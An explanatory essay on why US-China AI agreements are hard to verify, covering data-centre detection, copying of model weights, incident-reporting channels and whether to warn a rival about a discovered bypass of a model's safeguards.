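Large data centres are hard to hide. A site that can train a frontier model may use hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and satellites can photograph its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Inspectors could work out how much computing the site can do by counting its chips, but they would need its records, or monitoring equipment on the chips, to find out whether it had trained a new model or served customers. Both countries would fear that inspections could be used for espionage. As training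 becomes more efficient, more of the dangerous work could move to sites too small to attract attention.

Secret transfers and thefts are easier to detect with nuclear material than with AI models. Nuclear inspectors measure material and aim to notice if about eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, is missing. Copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so a state could secretly give a model to a partner, or lose it to thieves, and an inspector would find nothing missing.

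Any government can download published weights and measure what the model can do. Two rivals could therefore verify a promise not to publish models above an agreed level of biological capability, although they might argue about the test. Once a model is published, however, they couldn't verify a promise that no terrorist would use it, because a group can run its copy on a machine with no internet connection.

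When nobody can prevent or observe misuse, the two governments would have to rely on warning each other afterwards. The incident channel is meant for this, but in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements didn't say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

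An article in China-US Focus doubts the value of an AI hotline between the United States and China because earlier crisis lines between them have failed. In February 2023, for instance, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow agenda, modelled on the two militaries' talks about safety at sea, so that officials already know each other when something goes wrong.

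A government may also have good reasons not to send a warning. In June 2026, when American officials learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, an immediate alert to Beijing could have helped Chinese companies watch for attacks. It could also have prompted Chinese intelligence to look for the bypass before Anthropic closed it, and revealed to a competitor that America's best model had a flaw. Washington would be similarly suspicious of any delay in a Chinese warning. The two sides could agree to report only attacks that have already begun, which would reveal less but leave the other country less time to protect itself.
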